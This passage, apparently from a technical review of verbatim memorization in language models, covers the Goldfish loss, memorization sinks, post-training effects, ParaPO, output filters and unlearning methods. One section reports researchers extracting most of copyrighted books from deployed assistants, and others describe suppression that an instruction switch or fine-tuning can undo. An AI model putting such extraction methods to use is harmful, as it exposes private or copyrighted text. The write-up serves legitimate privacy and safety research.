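Differentially private training limits everything a model can learn from a record, including facts the developer wants it to learn. A developer who only wants to keep exact wording out of a model can change the training loss so that the model learns each passage with gaps. Another option is to give the network separate neurons for memorizing particular passages and delete them after training. Neither approach has a formal guarantee, so the evidence for each has to come from tests.

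### Leaving gaps in a passage

Ordinary pretraining makes every token of a passage more likely, given the tokens before it. The Goldfish loss, which Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, introduced, skips a fixed fraction of the tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i} G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1};\theta)$$

Here $G_i$ is 0 for a withheld token and 1 for any other, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens with $G_i = 1$. The model still reads the withheld tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them. When it generates the passage, it has to guess each withheld token, and a wrong guess usually makes the rest of the text diverge from the original.

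The gaps must fall in the same places in every copy. If the program chose them at random each time, a token withheld from one copy would usually count in the next, and the model would eventually learn the whole passage. The program therefore hashes the $h$ tokens before each position to a number between 0 and 1, so the same tokens always give the same number. If the number is below $1/k$, the program withholds the token at that position. Hans and colleagues mostly used $k = 4$ and $h = 13$, so the program withheld about one token in four. A news article then has almost the same gaps on every site that carries it, even if the headers and advertisements around it differ.

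A small $h$ would interfere with learning ordinary phrases. With $h = 7$, the model might never learn that "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" continues with "Power". A large $h$ avoids this, but two copies of a passage then have to match over a longer stretch before their gaps fall in the same places.

### How guessing limits recitation

Suppose a model has memorized every token that counted toward the training loss and guesses each withheld token correctly with probability $q$. If one token in four is withheld, a 50-token span has about 12 gaps, so the model recites the whole span with probability $q^{12}$. The table also includes $k = 50, the setting used for a large model discussed below.

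| Chance of guessing a withheld token | 50 tokens, k = 4 (12 gaps) | 50 tokens, k = 50 (1 gap) | 500 tokens, k = 50 (10 gaps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 in 4,000 | 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.80 | 7% | 80% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 54% | 95% | 60% |

The protection is weak if all the gaps are easy to predict, as in a software license or a proverb. But one gap at an unusual name or an unexpected adjective can be almost enough to stop a recitation.

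The protection also depends heavily on the passage's length. In an example from Hans and colleagues, the model predicts memorized tokens correctly with probability 0.999 and withheld ones with probability 0.95. Withholding one token in three lowers the chance of reciting 256 tokens from 77 to 1 percent, but the chance of reciting 16 tokens falls only from 98 to 75 percent. Short secrets therefore need other protection. If each digit of a ten-digit phone number is one token, the chance that no digit is withheld is about 6 percent when one token in 4 is withheld and 82 percent when one in 50 is.

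### The first experiments

Hans and colleagues first tried to force memorization by training Llama 2 7B for 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorized 84 of the articles verbatim with the ordinary loss and none with the Goldfish loss at $k = 4$.

They then trained 1.1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 20 billion tokens, including 2,000 Wikipedia passages that each appeared 50 times. They measured copying with Rouge-L, which is the length of the longest series of tokens that two texts share in the same order, divided by the length of the original. Other tokens can come in between, so Rouge-L also detects many near-verbatim copies. With $k = 3$ or $k = 4$, the scores mostly overlapped with those of a model that had never seen the passages. With $k = 4$, 81 percent of the recitations first went wrong at a withheld token, which is good evidence that withholding tokens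 caused the failure.

The model scored about as well on standard benchmarks as one trained with the ordinary loss. However, it learned from fewer tokens per pass, and with $k = 4$ it needed a third more training text to predict new text as well as the ordinary model.

The weights still contained a lot of information about the passages. A membership inference test that compares a text's probability with how well the text compresses identified 88.5 percent of the training passages while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of unseen ones. In the experiment with 100 articles, the Goldfish model's continuations scored 75 percent on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 97 percent for ordinary training and 5 percent for a model that had not seen the articles. This suits a developer who wants the model to learn facts without their wording, but it does not protect someone whose private details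 are in the text.

An attacker can also try several candidates at each gap. Because the withheld tokens served as context in training, the right candidate tends to make the tokens after it more probable. Hans and colleagues tested this with a beam search that kept 30 candidate texts. The model with $k = 3$ still resisted extraction, but the search's advantage over greedy decoding increased with $k$.

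The Goldfish loss has to be in place before a model learns a passage. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports using it with $k = 2$ to continue training models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Exact recitation fell to about the same level as for text left out of this training, but it rose slightly as the 405-billion model trained, probably because that model had already memorized the tokens the loss withheld during its original pretraining.

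### Apertus

The largest test so far is Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) pretrained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, using the Goldfish loss throughout. They set both $k$ and $h$ to 50, so they withheld only 2 percent of the tokens from the loss.

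These settings came from smaller experiments. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-style models on 83 billion tokens that included excerpts from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, each inserted 1 to 128 times. There were 500 excerpts inserted 128 times, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary loss recited 248 of them for 8,000 tokens from a 50-token prompt. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that with the Goldfish loss, recall stayed low in models of every size, though it rose slightly in the 8-billion-parameter model for the most repeated excerpts.

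The Apertus team planted Gutenberg excerpts in the same way and tested the base models, before post-training could hide any memorization. The table compares their results with those for ordinary training in the smaller experiment. Both tests used 500-token prompts, 500-token continuations and greedy decoding. Unrelated texts score about 0.18.

| Copies planted | Rouge-L, 8B model, ordinary loss | Rouge-L, Apertus 70B, Goldfish loss |
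|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| 8 | 0.191 | 0.183 |
| 64 | 0.888 | 0.184 |
| 128 | 0.965 | 0.188 |

Greedy decoding often made Apertus repeat itself, and this repetition alone could have produced low scores. The team therefore repeated the test with random sampling, which gave varied text and equally low scores. Scores stayed just as low with prompts of up to 5,000 tokens.

This is a strong result, but the Goldfish loss may not fully explain it. With $k = 50$, a model that had memorized everything except the withheld tokens would typically recite about 50 tokens before reaching its first gap, and more than a third of 50-token spans have no gap. Yet the longest unbroken run that Apertus 70B copied from an excerpt with 128 copies averaged only about 6 tokens, compared with 5 for excerpts it had never seen. The model had apparently not memorized even the tokens that were included in the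 loss. Dilution could explain part of this. The smaller experiment contained one copy of each of these excerpts per 650 million tokens, while Apertus 70B saw at most one per 23 billion. The *Hubble* experiments showed that models memorize a passage less when the same number of copies is spread through a larger dataset. Separating the two effects would require training a second Apertus with the ordinary loss, which would be very expensive.

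A model with a low Rouge-L score may also still retain traces of a text in its weights. In another experiment with the ordinary loss, Xu and colleagues placed 4,000 tokens of unrelated text before each planted excerpt. After 128 exposures, their 8-billion-parameter model scored only 0.181, reciting practically nothing. But it gave the correct next token an average probability (geometric mean) of 0.28, compared with 0.01 for excerpts seen once. The Apertus team measured copied text rather than token probabilities, so their tests could have missed a similar increase.

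Withholding 2 percent of the tokens seems to have little effect on benchmark scores. In comparisons between models trained on the same 83 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter Goldfish model scored 66.6 percent on HellaSwag, where the model picks a plausible continuation, and the ordinary model scored 65.7. On difficult science questions, the Goldfish model scored 46.7 percent and the ordinary model 46.0. The 1-billion-parameter Goldfish model did worse than its ordinary counterpart on those questions, with 32.3 percent against 35.2. Differences this small may be due to chance.

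### Copies with different gaps

The Apertus models did recite some excerpts. In 22 of 10,672 tests, the Rouge-L score was at least 0.7, and all 22 involved famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The rest of the training data contained many copies of these works, and the training loss skipped different tokens in those copies.

One changed token can alter the hash at each of the next $h$ positions. The planted excerpts had a line break about every 21 tokens, while copies on the web break their lines elsewhere. With $h = 50$, two such copies rarely share a run of tokens long enough to produce the same hash. The tokens withheld from each copy are then chosen independently, so only about one token in 2,500 is withheld from both, and a model that sees both copies can learn nearly the whole text. An extra space before a word can cause the same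 problem, because it may change how the tokenizer splits the word, even if the text looks identical to a reader.

Hans and colleagues recommend standardizing spaces and similar characters before computing the hash, which would help when copies differ in formatting but not when they differ in wording. In SlimPajama, heavily repeated sequences have an estimated four near-copies for every exact copy, so the Goldfish loss is weakest for the widely copied text that deduplication also handles badly. The Goldfish loss has one advantage over differential privacy, because it leaves the same gaps in a hundred identical copies of a passage, whereas that many copies would make a privacy guarantee useless.

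A model may also recall a passage almost verbatim, replacing a withheld word with a synonym and then returning to the original text. An exact-match test would miss this. Rouge-L would catch a long recitation of this kind, but an average over 500-token continuations can hide a few short ones. Span length also matters when testing models trained to fill in missing text from the words on both sides. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) reports that, given only the start of a passage, these models recovered short or partly matching spans more often than ordinary models did, but were less often confident about long exact continuations. A test at a single length could therefore make either kind of training look safer, depending on the length.

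### Memorization sinks

The Goldfish loss discards some of what a model could learn from every text. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) instead lets the model memorize repeated passages, but in neurons that the developer can switch off after pretraining. This works only if the developer prepared for it from the start. The paper's experiments suggest this is because, in ordinarily trained models, the neurons that store memorized natural text also support general language ability, so deleting them damages both.

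Ghosal and colleagues tried letting repeated passages update only one group of neurons while all other text updated the rest. They found that the second group learned nothing from the repeated passages, which made the model worse at predicting new text. The second group also came to depend on the first group's output during training, so switching the first group off hurt the model's performance further.

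The sink-neuron design shares most neurons among all texts. In the first experiments, 70 percent of the neurons in each feed-forward layer (a part of the network that processes each token separately) were always active, and the other 30 percent formed a pool of sink neurons. Each passage had an identification number that determined which 30 percent of the pool was active while the model trained on it. Every copy of a passage therefore used the same sink neurons, while most other passages used different combinations.

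The method relies on forgetting. Between two copies of a passage, the model trains on many other texts, which partly overwrite what the shared neurons memorized. General patterns such as grammar survive because those texts reinforce them. The passage's sinks are inactive for most of this time, so they keep more of its wording. When the passage appears again, the sinks already predict much of it, which leaves less error for the shared neurons to correct. After training, the developer switches off all the sinks.

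This worked fairly well in a small model trained on children's stories. With the sinks off, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about 66 percent of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. If the model that had not memorized them gave each correct token an average probability of 0.25, the model with its sinks off would give an average of about 0.40. Its chance of producing 50 exact tokens would still be only about one in $10^{20}$, but it would differ clearly from a retrained reference.

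Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones, but the remaining gap means the method had not fully removed the repeated stories. The models still predicted new stories better than models that had seen each story only once, so they kept the benefit of repetition. These datasets are thousands of times smaller than the one for Apertus.

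The method also depends on recognizing copies. It still worked when 10 percent of the repetitions had wrong identification numbers, but it isolated memorized text much less well at 50 percent. In the larger experiments, the number was a hash of all the tokens in a document, so changing one word would assign a near-copy to different sinks. In a dataset with as many near-copies as SlimPajama, inconsistent numbers would be the norm. A developer would need software that groups near-copies reliably, and that software could be used to delete them instead.

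*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) assigns sinks to sources instead of to individual passages. This suits a developer who has to remove everything from one publisher, though copies of that publisher's text on other sites would still need the right label.

### Separating whole topics

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) introduces *selective gradient masking*, a related method that isolates knowledge of a topic, such as dangerous biology. It reserves some of the model's parameters for text on that topic and prevents this text from updating any others. While the model trains on other text, the program sets the reserved parameters to zero so that the rest of the network learns to work without them, which addresses the dependence that Ghosal and colleagues found. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero permanently. The rest of the network learns nothing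 directly from the chosen text, which is the aim for a dangerous topic but a drawback for text the model should still learn from, such as a good novel.

Storing training data in a separate component helps only if the developer removes that component or keeps it private. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter memory model that is meant to retain training data. Given the start of an answer from a biology dataset, it reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 49.7 percent of cases, compared with 42.4 percent for a conventionally trained model of the same size.

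### Tests for hidden recall

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether harmless fine-tuning makes a Goldfish model reproduce passages it previously did not. The original Goldfish experiments include no such test, and the Apertus team measured recall only in base models. Ghosal and colleagues left resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

The closest evidence is about whether a model resists relearning a topic, and such resistance does not show that exact sentences are gone. *DETER* (2026) describes selective gradient masking as robust to fine-tuning that tries to restore the missing knowledge. It also notes that other methods proved substantially less durable under stronger fine-tuning than earlier studies had reported.

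There is some reason to expect that harmless fine-tuning would not restore whole passages in a model trained with the Goldfish loss. If every copy of a passage had the same gaps, the model was never trained to predict the withheld tokens, so fine-tuning has no complete recitation to restore. It might still make the model better at guessing those tokens, or bring out text the model learned from copies with different gaps. With sinks, further training could strengthen the memory that remains in the shared neurons.

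Apertus would suit this experiment because its weights and the planted excerpts are public. A researcher could fine-tune it on unrelated books, then compare the token probabilities of excerpts it was trained on 128 times with those of excerpts it was never trained on.

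## What later training and post-training do to stored text

An assistant usually recites less of its training text than the base model behind it. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025), in *ParaPO*, measured the difference between Meta's base model Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built from it. They prompted both with the openings of web pages and books, and counted a passage as recited if the continuation scored above 0.5 on Rouge-L. They also asked for the beginnings of public-domain books and poems by title. The figures are percentages of successful attempts:

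| Model | Web passages recited | Book passages recited | Famous texts quoted on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.4 | 16.0 | 26.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 22.1 | 1.8 | 30.0 |
| After preference training and reinforcement learning | 19.9 | 1.2 | 28.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning cut the recitation of books to about a ninth of its earlier level but made the model slightly better at quoting famous texts on request. A general loss of stored wording would have lowered both figures, so post-training seems mostly to have changed when the model recites. However, the two tests used different texts, so the model may have lost some of the book passages.

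### Why assistants recite less

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on conversations in which special markers separate the user's words from the reply, so someone who pastes the opening of a news article into a chatbot may get a summary, or a question about what to do with it, instead of the rest of the article. The standard extraction test gives the model only the article's earlier tokens, but a chat also includes the markers, which signal that a reply comes next. The probability of the article's next token can be close to zero in a chat and still be high after the bare text, because the chat format itself doesn't change the stored passage.

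Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, notes that chat models seldom output training text in standard tests, but that researchers have extracted it in other ways, such as by fine-tuning ChatGPT on new data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports a similar contrast between Llama 3.1 405B before and after instruction tuning, but its score counts five-word matches, which Cooper considers too short to demonstrate memorization.

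Preference training rewards the answers people like, and these can include refusing to copy out a novel or offering a summary instead. Reinforcement learning usually also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point. It maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r(y)$ is the score of an answer $y$, $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model before reinforcement learning, and the KL divergence measures how far their probabilities differ. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty stronger. This objective can change how the model answers a request, but it gives training no direct reason to change how the model continues an article that none of the prompts resemble.

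Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, tested a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the model still reproduced most of the examples it had memorized during fine-tuning. They counted an example as memorized only if a control model that had never seen it failed to complete it. Fine-tuning came just before reinforcement learning, so the model had little time to forget the examples.

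Output filters don't change a model's weights, so only training can alter a passage stored in them, usually as a side effect of teaching the model something else.

### How memorized passages fade

Memorized passages start to weaken during pretraining, because the model keeps training on other text after almost every passage it memorizes. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in a simplified network, the score of the correct next token falls at least in proportion to the number of further training steps, and faster if the other texts activate the same neurons. Wei and colleagues tested *Hubble* models every 2,000 steps and observed such a decline. Memorization of passages with 256 copies rose until the model had seen every copy, then decayed.

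Some memorized passages survive later training better than others. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. For each model, they compared 32 memorized passages that occur more than five times in the training data, 32 with at most five copies, and two control groups of passages that the final model does not recite. Memorization began early. By step 10,000 of about 143,000, the 1-billion-parameter model already ranked the correct next token first at more than 80 percent of positions in the memorized passages, almost twice the rate for the controls.

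To find out what preserves or damages a memory, they simulated a training step at each checkpoint and split the change in a passage's loss into contributions. A part $u$ of the weight update contributes

$$\Delta\ell(x) = -\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\,\cos(\Phi(x),u)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on passage $x$, averaged over the step, and $u$ is the amount training subtracts from the weights. The update makes the passage more probable when the cosine is positive and less probable when it is negative.

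From about step 256, updates from other training text weakened the model's memorization of passages with many copies, and this effect grew until the end of training. The model retained these passages because it kept training on new copies of them. For memorized passages with few copies, the cosine stayed near zero, so training on other text mostly didn't affect them. If post-training works the same way, it would erase widely copied passages faster than rare ones, which are more likely to be private. Nobody appears to have tested this. Eichin and colleagues studied small samples and models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the weakening effect was smaller in larger models.

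Forgetting is also uneven over time. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked email addresses through training and found that models constantly lost some memorized addresses and gained others. Many addresses became extractable only some time after the model had trained on them. A passage that cannot be extracted at one checkpoint may be extractable at a later one.

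### The OLMo 2 twin experiment

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) tracks documents from their first exposure to the end of post-training in OLMo 2 1B, an open model for which Ai2 has released the training data and intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 trained the model on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training. During mid-training, the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, falls steadily to zero.

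Banaei and colleagues repeated Ai2's mid-training from the same checkpoint, using the same random seed to keep the data in the same order, but replaced 0.2 percent of the text chunks with their own documents. Ai2's released model served as the control because the rest of its training data was the same.

The researchers formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and how well the model already predicted them. A coin flip decided which document in each pair to insert and which to hold out. The main results come from 4,832 pairs of scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and Stack Exchange posts, for which the model was trained on the inserted document once. The researchers had searched OLMo's earlier training data and dropped any candidate that shared at least 40 consecutive words with it.

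Let $L(d)$ be the average log-probability per token that a model gives document $d$. The document's gain is

$$\tau(d) = L_{\text{treated}}(d) - L_{\text{control}}(d)$$

and the effect of training on it is its gain minus its partner's gain. Subtracting the partner's gain matters because the inserted papers also taught the model to predict other papers. Papers held out of both runs gained 0.042 on average, which is more than the extra 0.023 that came from training on a paper itself. Without the partners, the researchers would have mistaken familiarity with scientific writing for memory of a document.

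A single exposure raised the average log-probability by 0.0221, which makes each token about 2.2 percent more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4 percent of pairs. A membership inference test that compared each document with its partner scored 0.767, where 0.5 is guessing. But at a threshold that flagged only 1 percent of unseen documents, the test detected just 3.8 percent of the inserted ones. Testing a collection of documents gives much stronger evidence. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test has an 80 percent chance of detecting that the model trained on the inserted documents.

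For papers that the researchers inserted up to 32 times, the effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. An extraction probability is a product of token probabilities, so linear growth in the log-probability means exponential growth in the chance of recitation. The last column converts the average effect into the factor by which the probability of a 50-token span increases:

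| Copies | Average effect per token | Factor for 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 55 |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 2,900 |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 13 million |
| 32 | 0.7258 | $6 \times 10^{15}$ |

Even with the largest factor, a model is very unlikely to recite a typical paper. If it gives the tokens of an unseen paper an average probability of 0.25, its chance of producing a given 50-token span is about one in $10^{30}$, and 32 copies raise this to only about one in $10^{14}$.

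#### Forgetting within mid-training

Across 24 checkpoints from mid-training, each document's effect jumped when the model trained on it and then decayed. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates had an average peak of 0.0843 and kept 21 percent of it. Those inserted after update 20,000 peaked at only 0.0217 but kept 82 percent. Both groups ended at about 0.018, so the fading can't be seen from the final model alone. Early documents had higher peaks because the learning rate was high, but they also had more training after them. The checkpoints were 1,000 updates apart and missed the true peaks, so early documents kept at most 21 percent.

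This balance depends on how the learning rate fell. In *Hubble*, models memorized text inserted late in training clearly more strongly than text inserted early, so a document's position in training doesn't have the same effect in every model.

#### After the full post-training recipe

Banaei and colleagues then put both models through Ai2's official post-training with identical data, order and seeds. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 860,000 examples, preference training on about 370,000 pairs of answers, and two rounds of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, mostly in mathematics. The table shows what remained of the effect of a single exposure:

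| Stage | Average effect per token | Share remaining | Membership inference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 0.0221 | 100% | 0.767 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0155 | 70% | 0.731 |
| Preference training | 0.0199 | 90% | 0.708 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0196 | 89% | 0.697 |

At the end, 89 percent of the average effect remained, as did 74 percent of the test's advantage over guessing. The effect recovered during preference training, although neither model saw the documents again. Some of the drop after supervised fine-tuning was therefore not a loss of information.

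The small size of the weight updates may explain much of this persistence. The highest learning rate in preference training was about 1/30 of the rate at the start of mid-training, and the highest rate in reinforcement learning was about 1/150 of it.

However, the average is a poor guide to any one document. The effects in individual pairs after mid-training correlated at 0.59 with those after supervised fine-tuning, but only at 0.32 with those after reinforcement learning, so post-training partly changed which documents showed the effect. The membership inference score fell from 0.962 to 0.745 for Stack Exchange posts but rose slightly, from 0.718 to 0.737, for scientific papers.

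The experiment covers one model with 1 billion parameters, and the inserted documents appeared only in the last 50 billion tokens before post-training. Banaei and colleagues measured likelihood but did not test whether the model could recite the documents. They scored the assistants on text without chat markers, which is the right way to look for a trace in the weights but does not measure what users would see. Their results show that ordinary post-training does little to erase the average trace of a document, but not that anyone could recover a sentence from that trace.

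### Exact recall in fine-tuned code models

Much lighter training can sharply reduce exact recitation. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) tested StarCoder2, a family of open models for programming, on 1,000 Java code samples that each had more than three duplicates in the pretraining data. They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 other Java files and repeated the test. With 100 tokens of context, the 15-billion-parameter model completed 45.5 percent of the samples exactly before fine-tuning and 15.5 percent after it. This is a drop of 30 percentage points, or about two thirds of what the test originally extracted, although the paper describes it as a loss of 30 percent of the extractable samples.

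This is compatible with the OLMo result, because a single changed token makes an exact match fail, and the StarCoder2 outputs stayed fairly close to the originals. Their average BLEU score, which measures overlapping word sequences, fell only from 71 to 54 out of 100.

Other results suggest that fine-tuning suppressed some of the samples without removing them. With 250 tokens of context, the fine-tuned model completed 23.5 percent of the samples, including some it had missed with a shorter prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model's completion rate fell from 39.5 percent to 1.5 percent after one pass over the fine-tuning data, then rose to 11.0 percent after the second. Salerno and colleagues had kept the test samples out of the fine-tuning data, so the model was probably recalling text it had already memorized. Java code is repetitive, though, so similar lines in the fine-tuning data may have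 helped it complete the samples.

The effect of fine-tuning also varied with the type of text. The 15-billion-parameter model completed 94 samples of license text before fine-tuning and 15 after. For ordinary program logic, the count fell from 136 to 62. License text is among the most widely copied text in code, so its steeper decline fits the finding that other training reduces memorization most for passages with many copies. Another possible explanation is that the fine-tuning files carried different licenses, which would have taught the models new wording for the same place in a file.

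### Training a model to avoid recitation

A developer can also train directly against recitation, without choosing particular works to forget as unlearning methods do. In paraphrase preference optimization, or ParaPO, Chen and colleagues searched a million web documents for passages that the model continued almost verbatim. They kept 16,000, had a larger model paraphrase each one, and used preference training to make the paraphrase more likely than the original. For an original $x$ and a paraphrase $y$, the loss is

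$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before this training and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the paraphrase relative to that of the original.

ParaPO cut the base model's recitation of book passages from about 16 to 1.6 percent, although none of the test passages were in ParaPO's training data. Recitation of web passages fell from 33.4 to 21.6 percent, and the ability to quote fell from 26.5 to 1.5 percent. Training on random passages that the model had not necessarily memorized lowered book recitation only to 12.6 percent. ParaPO apparently taught the model to recognize memorized text in general and avoid it.

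Chen and colleagues wanted the model to remain able to quote legitimately, so they put an instruction at the start of each training example. Half of the examples read "Copying: No", and training favored the paraphrase; the rest read "Copying: Yes", and training favored the original. The table compares two versions of Tülu 3 trained this way. The last column shows the score on an instruction-following test, on which Tülu 3 originally scored 78.2.

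| Training data | Copying | Web passages recited | Famous texts quoted | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase pairs only | No | 0.1% | 0.0% | 53.2 |
| Paraphrase pairs only | Yes | 14.4% | 21.0% | 77.3 |
| With general preference data | No | 7.6% | 10.5% | 71.9 |
| With general preference data | Yes | 16.1% | 27.5% | 76.2 |

This is an unusually clear demonstration of suppression. With copying switched off, the version trained only on paraphrase pairs reproduced almost none of the web passages, and an evaluator could easily have concluded that they were gone. Changing one word in the instruction brought many of them back with the same weights. Chen and colleagues describe the model as retaining its verbatim memory internally.

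ParaPO without the switch may weaken the memory more, because it lowers the probability of memorized text regardless of the instruction. But Chen and colleagues didn't test whether further training restores that text, and they studied only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

### Filters on the output

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, built a filter that makes exact copying above a set length impossible. Before the model emits a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a sequence of, say, ten tokens that occurs in the training data. If so, it sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. To make the check fast, the researchers stored the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that sometimes gives a false match but never misses a real one. The Bloom filter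 for the Pile took up only 1.6 gigabytes when limited to sequences that occur more than once.

The models still produced near-copies. After the filter blocked a token, a model might misspell a word, change the punctuation or write "&" for "and", and then continue the memorized text. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot had a filter against long exact matches at the time, but it still produced a well-known function from the video game *Quake* with renamed variables.

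A better filter could compare texts more loosely, but it would also block more harmless output. Even then, it would be a reasonable safeguard only for a model that users reach through a company's servers. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.

### Books recovered from deployed models

Commercial assistants combine post-training with filters and other safeguards, but some have still reproduced whole books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025. The researchers tried to recover 13 books, 11 of them under copyright in the United States. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the original nearly word for word and in the right order.

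From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they recovered more than 94 percent of four books. *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* are under copyright, while *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein* are in the public domain. All four assistants produced thousands of words of *Harry Potter*:

| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* recovered | Longest passage in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
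| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

The researchers used different settings for each model and usually report the run that recovered the most, so the table can't be used to rank the models. They also chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized, so the results don't indicate how much of an ordinary book these assistants could reproduce. None of the assistants produced the less famous novel *The Duchess War* or a novel published in July 2025, after their training had ended. All four assistants are now more than a year old, and their successors may behave differently.

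The base versions of these assistants are not public, so nobody outside the companies can measure how much post-training weakened memorization of the books. The weights clearly still held enough to reproduce long stretches of them. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. The researchers recovered more of the text with a more intensive procedure that covered each chapter separately.

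## Unlearning and editing chosen passages

Ordinary post-training doesn't let a developer choose which passages a model stops reproducing, even if a publisher finds its novel in a chatbot's output and wants it removed. Unlearning methods change a finished model so that it stops reproducing a chosen set of texts, called the forget set. Ideally, the result would behave like the retrained reference, which never saw those texts. Most methods train the model against the forget set. Others locate the parts of the network involved in recitation and change only those.

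### Gradient ascent

The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs pretraining in reverse and adjusts the weights to make the forget set less probable. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\bigl[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

where $D_F$ is the forget set, $x$ is the start of a text, $y$ is its continuation, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the continuation. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reported that this made models forget chosen sequences, with little or no damage to the larger ones.

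Later experiments had worse results, and the formula suggests why. A logarithm has no lower limit, so training can always reduce this loss further by making the passage less probable. The updates also don't shrink as this happens. In a simple classifier, the gradient on the correct token's score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. Ordinary training therefore slows down as $p$ rises from 0.01 to 0.99, because this factor falls from 0.99 to 0.01. Gradient ascent reverses the direction of the update but not its size, so it changes the score least when the token is very probable and most when it is already improbable. These updates also change weights that the model needs for other text.

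Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested unlearning on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on all the authors, then tried to make it forget 1, 5 or 10 percent of them. Under gradient ascent, the model briefly became more like a reference model retrained without those authors, then much less like it, as its general performance collapsed and its answers turned into gibberish. A developer could stop before the collapse, but the right moment varied between cases without a clear pattern.

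### Negative preference optimization

Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed a loss that weakens its own push as the model forgets. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before unlearning. Apart from a constant factor, this is the ParaPO loss without the paraphrase, so training tells the model what to avoid but not what to write instead. The loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient of the ascent loss multiplied by a weight for each passage:

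$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_0^{\beta}}$$

The weight $W$ starts at 1 and shrinks as the passage becomes less probable. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, and the average token probability of a 50-token passage falls from 0.95 to 0.60. The probability of the whole passage then falls by a factor of about $10^{10}$, so $W$ is about 0.18 and the push has less than a fifth of its original strength. The model would now recite the passage only about once in $10^{11}$ attempts, but it still predicts most of the tokens. NPO is gentler partly because its push weakens while the model may still retain much of the passage.

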